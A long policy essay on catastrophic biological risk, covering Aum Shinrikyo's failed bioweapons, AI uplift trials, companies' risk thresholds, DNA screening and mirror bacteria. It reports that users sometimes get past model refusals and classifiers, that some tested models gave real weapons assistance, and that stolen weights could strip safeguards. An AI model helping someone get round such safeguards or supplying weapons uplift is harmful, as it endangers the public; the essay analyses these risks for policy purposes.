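Aum Shinrikyo's serious biological work concerned a bacterial toxin and anthrax. In 1990 and 1993, the cult released large amounts of the material it had made in and around Tokyo, but apparently nobody fell ill. Members also exposed mice to the supposed toxin and saw no effects. One man reportedly slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but stayed healthy. Most likely, the cult never had a dangerous form of either bacterium.

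In 1993, Aum's own failures protected Tokyo better than the police did. People in one neighbourhood complained that year about a foul smell from the cult's building. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult attacked the city's subway in 1995.

### Why Aum failed

The best study of the failure is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, led the team, which interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row. The Japanese authorities had apparently never questioned these leaders in detail about biology, because they were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people.

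One obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully get from written instructions. A recipe doesn't tell a beginner what dough should feel like, and an experienced baker may not be able to explain it. Growing living organisms is harder still, because they can die, change or get mixed up with other organisms, and an inexperienced person may not notice. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo had studied viruses and had no such feel for bacteria, although an outsider might have taken him for an expert in the right subject.

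The other obstacle was the way Asahara ran the cult. The biological work started, stopped and changed direction largely on his whims. When the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It later began large-scale production without any sign that it had made something harmful. Only about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle took part in the attacks, partly because most members did not know what the cult's factories were for. The cult had also killed a member who wanted to leave, which probably discouraged others from telling Asahara that his project was not working.

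The Soviet programme suffered from a leader's whims too, and on a much larger scale. Its founder, Yakov Fishman, lost his post in Stalin's purges in 1937. Stalin and his successor Nikita Khrushchev also backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and until 1964 Soviet biologists could not openly teach or practise genetics. In the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. But the state had dozens of institutes, and its secret police made the microbiologists they arrested work in prison laboratories. It could lose people and years and still have enough of both, while Aum had only a few amateurs and about five years.

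After its biological attacks failed, Aum turned to chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Danzig thinks chemistry suited the cult better because a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Even so, 13 deaths is a small number for such a rich group attacking crowded trains, and attacks with ordinary explosives have killed many times more people.

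Rosenau (2001) concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that killing large numbers of people with biological weapons is much harder than many writers had claimed. Leitenberg had already made a similar argument in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*. He complained that the United States was spending billions of dollars on defences against terrorism partly because people had drawn the wrong lesson from a group that had "utterly and totally failed". Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

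Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS study, is more cautious. He thinks Aum failed as much because it was inept as because the task was hard, and that a better-run group might make fewer mistakes. But he also thinks that if Aum had solved its main problem, several other problems would have stopped it, and that its members would probably have infected themselves. His second point seems to me the stronger one when the question is extinction, since a group would need to overcome all of these problems and then do something the Soviet Union never managed.

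### Who would want everyone dead

Asahara's expectation that his followers would survive is typical. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) argues that an actor who deliberately caused human extinction would have to want everyone else to die and not care about surviving. Torres sorts the possible actors into five types.

| Type of actor | Example | Would universal death serve its aims? |
|---|---|---|
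| Superintelligent machine | An AI with a goal that takes no account of people | Possibly, if people were in its way |
| Person with a private grievance | The two Columbine school killers of 1999 | Possibly, if the grievance grew to cover the whole world |
| Environmental extremist | James Lee, who took hostages at an American television company in 2010 | For a few, who think other species need people gone |
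| Religious terrorist | Aum Shinrikyo, Islamic State | Rarely, since believers usually expect to be saved |
| Rogue state | North Korea | No, since its rulers want land and subjects |

Most terrorists fit none of these types. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, cites the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reunited Ireland by killing the Irish. Members of some religious groups have killed themselves, as 39 members of Heaven's Gate did in California in 1997. Other groups have hoped for the death of nearly everyone else. Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and the death of nearly everyone else.

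This is reassuring, but Torres's test is too strict. A cult could kill everyone without being suicidal if it wrongly believed that God or a vaccine would protect its members. The test also works badly for states, because a government that normally wants land and subjects may want something else when it is about to lose a war, as Hitler did in March 1945.

Torres also asks who would press a button that destroyed the world, and thinks the Columbine killers plausibly would have, though nobody can check this. A button also removes most of what makes causing extinction difficult, since pressing it takes no skill or help and leaves no time for second thoughts. Someone who would press it in a rage might never spend ten years learning microbiology to do the same thing.

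Two college students in Chicago, aged 18 and 19, founded R.I.S.E., a group that planned to use disease to replace humanity with its own small band of survivors. They recruited only a handful of others. In January 1972 two of the recruits went to the authorities, and the police arrested the founders before they had harmed anyone. The students had no realistic chance of killing humanity, and they appear to have reduced their plan to a much smaller one before their arrest. But the case shows how the need for help can stop such a plot early, because the founders had to tell people what they wanted to do, and some of those people were horrified.

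### Three ways for terrorists to cause extinction

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists could destroy humanity or its civilisation: by attacking directly, by sabotaging something that protects people from another disaster, and by unintentionally making a later disaster worse.

A direct attack needs the most skill. Terrorists could not get enough nuclear weapons of their own, so they would have to use a disease or some technology that doesn't exist yet, or trick nuclear states into a war. They might provoke a war by breaking into a warning system or by making an attack look like the work of a rival government. Aum had a similar idea of setting off an apocalyptic war. This method is unreliable because political and military leaders would have to react as the terrorists hoped, which is likely only when relations between the states are already very bad.

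Sabotage may need no more than a few explosives or one person in the right job. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a terrorist at NASA who ruins a mission to deflect a large asteroid heading for the earth. The limit does not protect against this, because someone much too weak to destroy humanity could still prevent others from saving it. But such sabotage would matter only while a disaster of that kind was on its way. An attack on an ordinary climate summit would achieve little, because governments could hold another one a few weeks later.

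The unintended route starts with terrorists who have ordinary aims. If a group killed many people with an artificial disease, frightened governments might ban much of the research that had made it possible. Scientists might then lack the tools to fight a far worse natural disease years later. Terrorists could also distract governments from other dangers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 turned American policy towards terrorism for years.

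Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the overall likelihood "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. They think a direct attack would take far more expertise and money than terrorist groups have, even state-backed ones, and that the other two routes depend too much on circumstances. Their judgement is preliminary, and they put no number on it. There is little evidence to base a number on, since every known attempt failed long before it could threaten humanity. I trust their reasons more than the phrase "extremely low", which could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a billion.

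### Terrorist weapons since 2001

Bergen's review supports their view of what terrorists can do. In 2001 Osama bin Laden claimed to have nuclear and chemical weapons. A Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had met him and sketched a nuclear bomb for him, but bin Laden almost certainly had none of the material needed to build one. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. According to Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, the deaths were caused by the explosions rather than the chlorine.

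Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had advantages that Aum lacked. It held large parts of Syria and Iraq from 2014, could tax more people than live in New York City, and had some 30,000 fighters. It used chlorine dozens of times and made mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but its mustard gas was weaker than the kind armies used in the First World War. Bergen also lists people in Britain, Germany and India who had tried or begun to make the poison ricin, but none of them managed to use it.

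He doesn't think this was only a matter of skill. Terrorists tend to use weapons that are easy to get and that reliably work. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Terrorists have also mostly wanted to frighten or drive out an enemy, or to rule a territory, and guns serve those aims better than a plague would. Most have therefore had little reason to try biological weapons, so the record is weaker evidence than it seems of how difficult those weapons are.

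### Do skill and murderous motive meet?

According to one argument, humanity is safe because the people who could make terrible weapons, such as biologists with careers and families, don't want to use them, while the fanatics who want to use them don't have the laboratories to make them.

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior biological weapons researcher at a US government laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before he could stand trial. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence by itself could not prove where the anthrax came from, though the FBI also relied on other evidence. If the FBI was right, one experienced researcher with access to a government laboratory killed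 people with anthrax, which Aum could not do with all its money.

Ivins did not try to kill as many people as possible. Some of the letters included instructions to take penicillin, which can treat anthrax. The FBI thought he may have wanted to revive interest in the anthrax vaccine he had worked on. His case is strong evidence that a skilled scientist may be willing to kill strangers, but it doesn't show that such a person would want to kill everyone.

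Aum's scientists are similar evidence. They were well educated, joined a movement that welcomed the end of the world, and worked on its weapons. Other terrorists are often educated too. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 people involved in five major jihadist attacks between 1993 and 2005, and found that more than half had gone to university and everyone who had planned the attacks had a degree. Engineering was the most popular subject. An engineer is no better prepared to grow bacteria than Endo was, but someone who can finish an engineering degree could probably have finished a biology degree instead.

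The 65,000 people in the Soviet programme are an even larger exception to the idea that knowledge makes people unwilling to work on mass killing. Most of them were probably no more murderous than other scientists. They had orders and good jobs, and some believed that the Americans were doing the same. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists were suddenly short of money, and they had knowledge that a terrorist group might have bought. Yet Leitenberg reports that there was apparently almost no proliferation from the programme. Western governments helped by paying to convert many of the laboratories to civilian work.

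So people with the skill to kill are fairly often willing to do it, especially when a state brings skill and willingness together. But skilled people rarely want to kill everyone. Part of the reason may be that two rare traits seldom occur in the same person by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants everyone dead and one in a hundred thousand has the skill to make a weapon that could do it. If the two traits are independent, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 with the motive and 80,000 with the skill, but on average only 0.08 with both. If a hundred times as many people had the skill, an average of eight would have both.

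Motive and skill are probably not independent. Years of laboratory training give colleagues time to notice that someone is dangerous, and people who hate everyone may not last long in a team. But a person with the motive can also set out to acquire the skill. The motive and the skill can also belong to different people. Asahara knew no microbiology, so he recruited people who he thought did, and they served him even though he was asking them to help end the world. Aum therefore had both motive and scientific education, but it still lacked experience.

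That shortage may not last. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that new tools in biology reduce the training people need, and that student teams now do work that recently required experienced specialists. They also expect practical obstacles to remain for some time, though experts disagree about how serious they are. Bergen thinks the barriers that stopped terrorists for a quarter of a century may now fall, because AI could give people with the motive some of the skill they lack.

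## AI assistance to people who would make biological weapons

Dario Amodei fears that AI will supply the kind of experience that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. He builds on a warning from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote in 2000 that new technologies would let individuals cause destruction that had previously taken a state, without large factories or rare materials. Amodei's version of the argument, from January 2026, has five premises:

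1. Killing a great many people takes both a motive and the ability to do it.
2. For biological weapons, the ability has required expert training, which few people have.
3. People with that training seldom want to kill strangers, because they tend to be disciplined and have careers to lose.
4. AI could walk an untrained person through the whole process over weeks or months, correcting mistakes along the way.
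5. Among the millions of people without the training, some want to kill as many others as they can.

He concludes that unless something else stops them, one of these people will eventually kill a huge number of others, perhaps millions. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he worries about the risk that builds up over several years.

History supports fairly well the premise that few people have the skill to make biological weapons. The premise that skilled people lack the motive is weaker, as the Soviet programme and the 2001 anthrax letters suggest. But the argument can hold without that second premise if many people have the motive and lack the skill, because AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

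Most of the dispute is about whether AI can do this. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

### Tests on a screen

AI does best on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, some with pictures. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the leading model in 2025 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialities. The experts averaged 22 per cent. Anthropic reports a score of 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its system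 card, the report on abilities and risks that came with the model in September 2026.

This shows that the models know a lot of practical virology, but specialists wrote the questions. A beginner with a failed experiment would have to work out what to ask and notice if the answer was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the company Scale AI and the non-profit organisation SecureBio, tested whether beginners could obtain this knowledge. Ten people without a scientific background answered biology questions over two months, using AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, worked on longer problems on a computer, the longest taking up to 13 hours. Most of them did one problem each, with or without AI. Across eight sets of tasks, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and the true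 figure probably lies between 2.6 and 6.9.

Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups took. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI or ask colleagues, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The AI models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so many of the beginners probably made the answers worse.

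### A trial in a real laboratory

Growing an organism takes practical skill as well as correct answers. The best evidence on that skill comes from the largest public trial of its kind, which Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions attempting five tasks. The tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells and producing a harmless virus, and together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

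The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' biology filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the work. Four of the people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of those without it (6.6 per cent), so AI made no detectable difference on the main measure.

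The more detailed results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group had got that far. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Amodei's "doubling" fits within this range, but his "tripling" doesn't. Anthropic's own trials from that period asked people to write plans that nobody carried out, so his estimate and this one may both be right but measure different things.

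Beginners had trouble using the models' help. The models gave them useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong answers about assembling DNA. Both the group with AI and the group without it said YouTube had helped them most. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think AI was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

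This trial doesn't prove that AI is harmless, because so few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The models were also more than a year older than those of late 2026. But someone working secretly at home would have a much harder time than the participants, who had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find their own materials or combine the tasks into one project.

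More than half of the beginners without AI also learned to grow human cells, which specialists had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a teacher. So some of the tacit knowledge that Aum lacked may be easier to pick up than people thought, with or without AI. But more than nine in ten of the participants still failed because they lacked the rest of it.

### Trials with trained biologists

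Anthropic has mostly tested people who already know biology. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons experience, had 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a particular virus. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would have ruined the work. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, while 10 people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. A control group of six people who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Even the best plan had two of these mistakes, so none would have worked.

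These groups were small and worked under different conditions. People using an even older model, Opus 4.5, made fewer mistakes than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Someone with a plan free of mistakes would still have to do all the laboratory work.

Another ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much better because of AI. The trial had no comparison group working without AI, so it could not measure how much the model helped. Experts in virology and weapons defence who worked with the same model produced plans that they themselves judged largely feasible, and on average they said it saved them meaningful time.

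This matters for Amodei's argument, which is about people with no skill. Several of the experts thought the model helped most with the subjects they knew least about, as he would expect, but one pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors in those subjects. In September, Anthropic's testers again found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them into the next step. So far, AI seems to have sped up skilled people more reliably than it has enabled beginners to do the work.

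AI may already let one kind of expert replace another. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams worked on protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled at using AI, and two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. A terrorist group with one non-specialist biologist might therefore need fewer recruits than before, and so have fewer people who could betray it.

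### How the companies rate their models

Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use known biological or chemical weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-class specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

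Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether its recent models cross the lower threshold, so it treats them as if they do. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided that the model did not cross the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It rated the overall risk as low, though higher than for any earlier model.

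Anthropic changed the wording of the higher threshold between April and June. Under the April wording, a model crossed it if it gave "significant" help to expert-backed teams trying to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that many models already did so on a very literal reading, and said it would probably rewrite the rule. Under the new wording, a model has to replace the experts, not just help them. The revision may describe the danger better, but Mythos 5 would have been more likely to cross the old threshold.

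Mythos 5.1 also stayed below the higher threshold in September. Testers said it rarely produced new ideas, offered over-optimistic plans and sometimes guessed at important quantities. MCNAIR reviews the public evidence for this rating and notes that the rating depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Such evaluations tend to use few people, who can disagree widely. Two of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero.

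The newest version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of another exercise for teams using the model. No team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best came from a team that already had expertise in the subject. But graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while the estimate for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic again decided that the model was below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but doubts that such tests would reveal a dangerous model in advance.

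OpenAI uses a different scale, on which "Critical" is the level above "High". In 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer by itself, as High in biology and chemistry. It did this as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the system deserved the rating. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model rated Critical, for its skill at attacking computers (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with biological weapons. All three companies have therefore taken precautions before they had proof of danger.

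The companies are rating their own products, and they have reasons both to overstate and to understate the danger. A high risk rating can make a model look powerful, but it can also delay a release or bring in regulators. None of these ratings comes from watching a beginner try to make a weapon, which would be unethical to arrange.

### Viruses that AI has designed

AI can also do some of the designing. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used an AI system to write complete genetic sequences for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Bergen, in CTC Sentinel, notes that these viruses do not cause disease in people and might be useful against harmful bacteria, but thinks they raise serious questions about safety. The system's developers had kept its training data free of viruses that infect people, animals or plants.

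The result shows that AI can write a working genome, which is a different ability from answering questions about one. But experienced scientists chose the goal, built the viruses and threw away the roughly 95 per cent of designs that failed. These viruses are among the simplest known, and the scientists could test them quickly on dishes of bacteria. Nobody could safely or legally test hundreds of designs for a human disease in the same way.

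A 2022 chemistry experiment illustrates the gap between designing a weapon and making one. Researchers changed a drug-discovery model to search for poisons, and within hours it had listed thousands of potentially toxic compounds. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin pointed out that the list doesn't show that anyone could make the compounds or that they would be stable. Drug companies use the same method to look for medicines, and very few of the candidates become products.

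General-purpose AI models are also getting better at design. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 specialists on a task that involved designing genetic sequences, and the model matched the best of them. This skill would help a professional laboratory much more than it would help a person who cannot yet keep cells alive.

### Would violent people bother?

Even if AI removed every technical difficulty, terrorists might still prefer the simple, reliable weapons they have mostly used so far. Driving a truck into a crowd takes even less preparation than a shooting.

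Terrorists take up new tools once those tools are easy to use. In a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and learned that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State had travelled to train them in person. None of this involved biological weapons. The study weakens the idea that militants are too old-fashioned to use AI, but it also fits the preference for familiar weapons, since they used AI to make better bombs.

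Amodei thinks the best objection is that many violent loners act on impulse, while making a biological weapon would take months of patient technical work even with AI guidance. A disease might also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't suit the military fantasies that attract many killers. He calls this "very flimsy protection" because motives can change and ideological terrorists can be very patient. The men behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, spent years preparing. He also worries that advances in biology could one day allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would appeal to people who don't want to kill at random.

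The patience objection seems stronger than Amodei allows when applied to one person, but weaker when applied to the whole world. Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people who are already trying, not how many more would try if the task looked easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt an attack and each has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. An attack would then succeed about once a century. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as the Active Site trial suggests for a single task, that would become about once every 70 years. If AI also made the task look easy enough that a hundred people a year tried instead of ten, it would become about once every seven years. A small measured uplift is therefore only partly reassuring, because most of the danger could come from extra attempts, which laboratory trials can't count.

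### A mass-casualty attack is not extinction

Almost all this evidence is about attacks that might kill thousands or millions of people. Anthropic's lower threshold covers known weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh found no credible path from a natural pandemic alone to human extinction. COVID-19 killed perhaps 15 to 30 million people, less than half a per cent of humanity. An attack that killed 300 million, ten times the higher estimate, would be one of the worst events in history but would leave about 96 per cent of humanity alive.

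Amodei's argument is also mainly about mass murder. He fears that AI will give a disturbed loner the abilities of a PhD virologist. But even the Soviet Union, with thousands of trained scientists, probably could not have killed everyone, and an amateur with one virologist's abilities could do no more. To make extinction achievable, AI would have to help people do something no team of experts has managed, such as creating a weapon unlike any known disease. Anthropic's higher threshold comes closer to measuring this, but a weapon could cross it and still leave billions of survivors. Amodei discusses one possible exception, mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all known life.

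AI could still make extinction more likely indirectly, for example through an engineered epidemic during a nuclear winter, or several epidemics at once. Humanity could then become less safe even if there were still no one who could destroy it.

### Safeguards in the models

If AI removes the need for skill, preventing biological attacks will depend more on other barriers. Companies train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons. Because users can sometimes get around this training, Anthropic and some other companies add classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Amodei says that classifiers account for nearly 5 per cent of the running costs of some models. A competitor could save that money by omitting them, and in January 2026 no law required companies to keep them.

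Anthropic also limits who may use its models' strongest biology abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing medical research can apply for access to Mythos. In effect, this restores part of the old barrier, because people must belong to a recognised institution to get the most powerful help.

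It is hard to block only dangerous questions, because a doctor and a poisoner may ask the same one. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked a great deal of ordinary biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company changed them to block about 85 per cent less, although they still covered work such as virology and toxicology. A filter as broad as the first version would be hard to keep for long, because it drives away scientists who might be working on vaccines.

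Safeguards also vary a lot between companies. In research that Bergen cites, the non-profit organisation Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third of the models gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack. Nearly 90 per cent of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they'd had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. They used models from 2025, so this is weak evidence about the newest classifiers. But an attacker needs only one helpful model, so even the strictest company cannot protect the public by itself.

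Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard. Their developers let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it on their own computers. The developer then can't monitor conversations, close the account of a user who seems dangerous or take the model back. If open models keep catching up with the best closed ones, safeguards on closed models will limit access to a dangerous ability only until an open model has it too. Even a year's delay would be worthwhile if governments used it to put up other barriers.

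Theft could have a similar effect. Anthropic wrote in June that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biology abilities without the safeguards, perhaps by stealing the weights. The company did not think states were prioritizing this. A state would also gain less from the model than a terrorist group would, because it can hire biologists. But it might not keep a stolen model secret.

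### Screening orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories. They can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Unlike a safeguard inside an AI model, these checks work the same way whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

Screening by DNA suppliers is also far from complete. Amodei cites a study by MIT researchers in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The study suggests that almost no suppliers were stopping such orders in practice, though receiving DNA is a long way from having a working virus. The beginners in the Active Site trial started with the right materials and mostly failed.

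When Amodei wrote in January 2026, no US federal rule required suppliers to screen orders. A 2024 White House framework had told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that did, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, in a bill that needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Amodei supports a legal duty to screen as a supplement to safeguards on AI. He would first require AI companies to be open about risks, then add stricter rules as the evidence grows, and he thinks the time for such rules on biological weapons may be close.

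If prevention fails, people can still watch for new diseases, clean the air in buildings and develop vaccines quickly. Amodei expects these measures to give only limited help, because a disease spreads by itself while a vaccine has to reach huge numbers of people one at a time. That is a good reason to fear for millions of lives, but preventing extinction is easier than preventing mass death, because a response that came too late for most cities could still be in time for islands, remote settlements and anyone else who had isolated themselves.

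## Mirror bacteria

Isolation protects people from an epidemic mainly because epidemics end. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), a paper by 38 scientists, warned of an infection that might not end, caused by mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecules. These bacteria might live in soil and water as well as in people, animals and plants, so anyone who hid from them would still encounter them on coming out.

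### Left and right hands

Many molecules come in two forms that, like left and right hands, have the same parts but are mirror images, so turning one never makes it match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units.

Biological molecules mostly work by fitting together. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. An immune cell that recognises bacteria by the shape of their surface molecules might miss a mirror bacterium. A microscopic predator might swallow one but not be able to digest it. A virus that infects bacteria could not reproduce inside one, because the cell could not read the virus's genes.

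A mirror bacterium's parts would all fit each other, so it could in principle live as well as an ordinary one. Somebody would have to build it, because it could not evolve from ordinary life. Evolution works in small steps, and this change would require reversing all of a cell's molecules at once.

### How the warning came about

Some biologists once thought this mismatch made mirror life safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that Ed Regis and George Church imagined it in their book *Regenesis* as a closed system that would not affect other life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

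*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how several of the scientists involved changed their minds. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, attended the 2019 workshop that recommended the funding and remembers no immunologist or infectious disease specialist being there. In 2022, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in Esvelt's reasoning, and none of them could. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the idea that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Adamala, who had received part of the 2019 funding, joined the group and became convinced of the threat.

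People who give up their own project are unlikely to be exaggerating its dangers to advance their careers. But those who started the inquiry were looking for catastrophes. Esvelt's work received money from Open Philanthropy, which had a programme on catastrophic biological risks. Now called Coefficient Giving, it also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the main organisation working on the issue.

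### Food and competitors

A mirror bacterium could not eat most of the sugars that ordinary bacteria live on, but some nutrients have no handedness. Common bacteria can grow on these alone in laboratory experiments, and such nutrients occur in soil, fresh water and the body. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, still expect mirror bacteria to grow more slowly than their ordinary competitors, which is a concession because Vaughn Cooper co-wrote the 2024 warning.

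They reply that a population grows whenever births outnumber deaths, and that viruses, the most common cause of death among bacteria, could not infect mirror bacteria. In an invented example, ordinary bacteria in a pond increase by 10 per cent an hour through division and lose 10 per cent to viruses, predators and other causes, so their numbers stay level. Mirror bacteria that gained only 4 per cent an hour and lost 2 per cent would double in about a day and a half, but they would die out if they lost 5 per cent. Nobody has measured either rate for mirror bacteria, and competition for food could slow their division.

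Experiments support the claim that mirror bacteria could find food, but the claim that they would thrive among competitors is an inference. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas doubts they would be much of a threat. He told Ornes they come "about position 382" on his list of possible harms to the human race, though he wants more research because so much is unknown.

### Infection

The body's first line of defence recognises bacteria by molecules that nearly all have a handedness. The second line, which includes antibodies, can in principle learn to recognise almost any shape, so the immunologist Timothy Hand was at first unworried about mirror bacteria. But the second line normally responds only after it receives a signal from the first and after cells cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces. Hand now thinks several of these steps could fail.

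Experiments support part of this, showing that mirror proteins resist cutting and don't reliably provoke antibodies. In a talk to immunologists, *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, Stamper (2026) reported that published studies mostly found weak immune responses or none. Many of those studies are old, and ordinary amino acids may have contaminated the samples. Contamination would tend to make the immune response look stronger than it was, so it gives little reason to doubt that the responses were weak. Newer evidence is a little more encouraging. In *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life*, Wang (2026) described preliminary work in which mice made antibodies against short mirror proteins joined to other molecules, though nobody has shown that such antibodies would protect an animal.

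The immune system might detect a whole mirror bacterium more easily than a single mirror protein. Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China and the best-known critic of the warning, points to glycans, complex sugars whose handedness varies more in nature than that of proteins. A mirror bacterium would contain glycans, which might provoke a stronger immune response. The body also has defences that don't depend on handedness, such as reactive forms of oxygen. The biomedical engineer Neha Kamat (2025) suggested in *Mirror Image Biology* that these would still work, perhaps more slowly.

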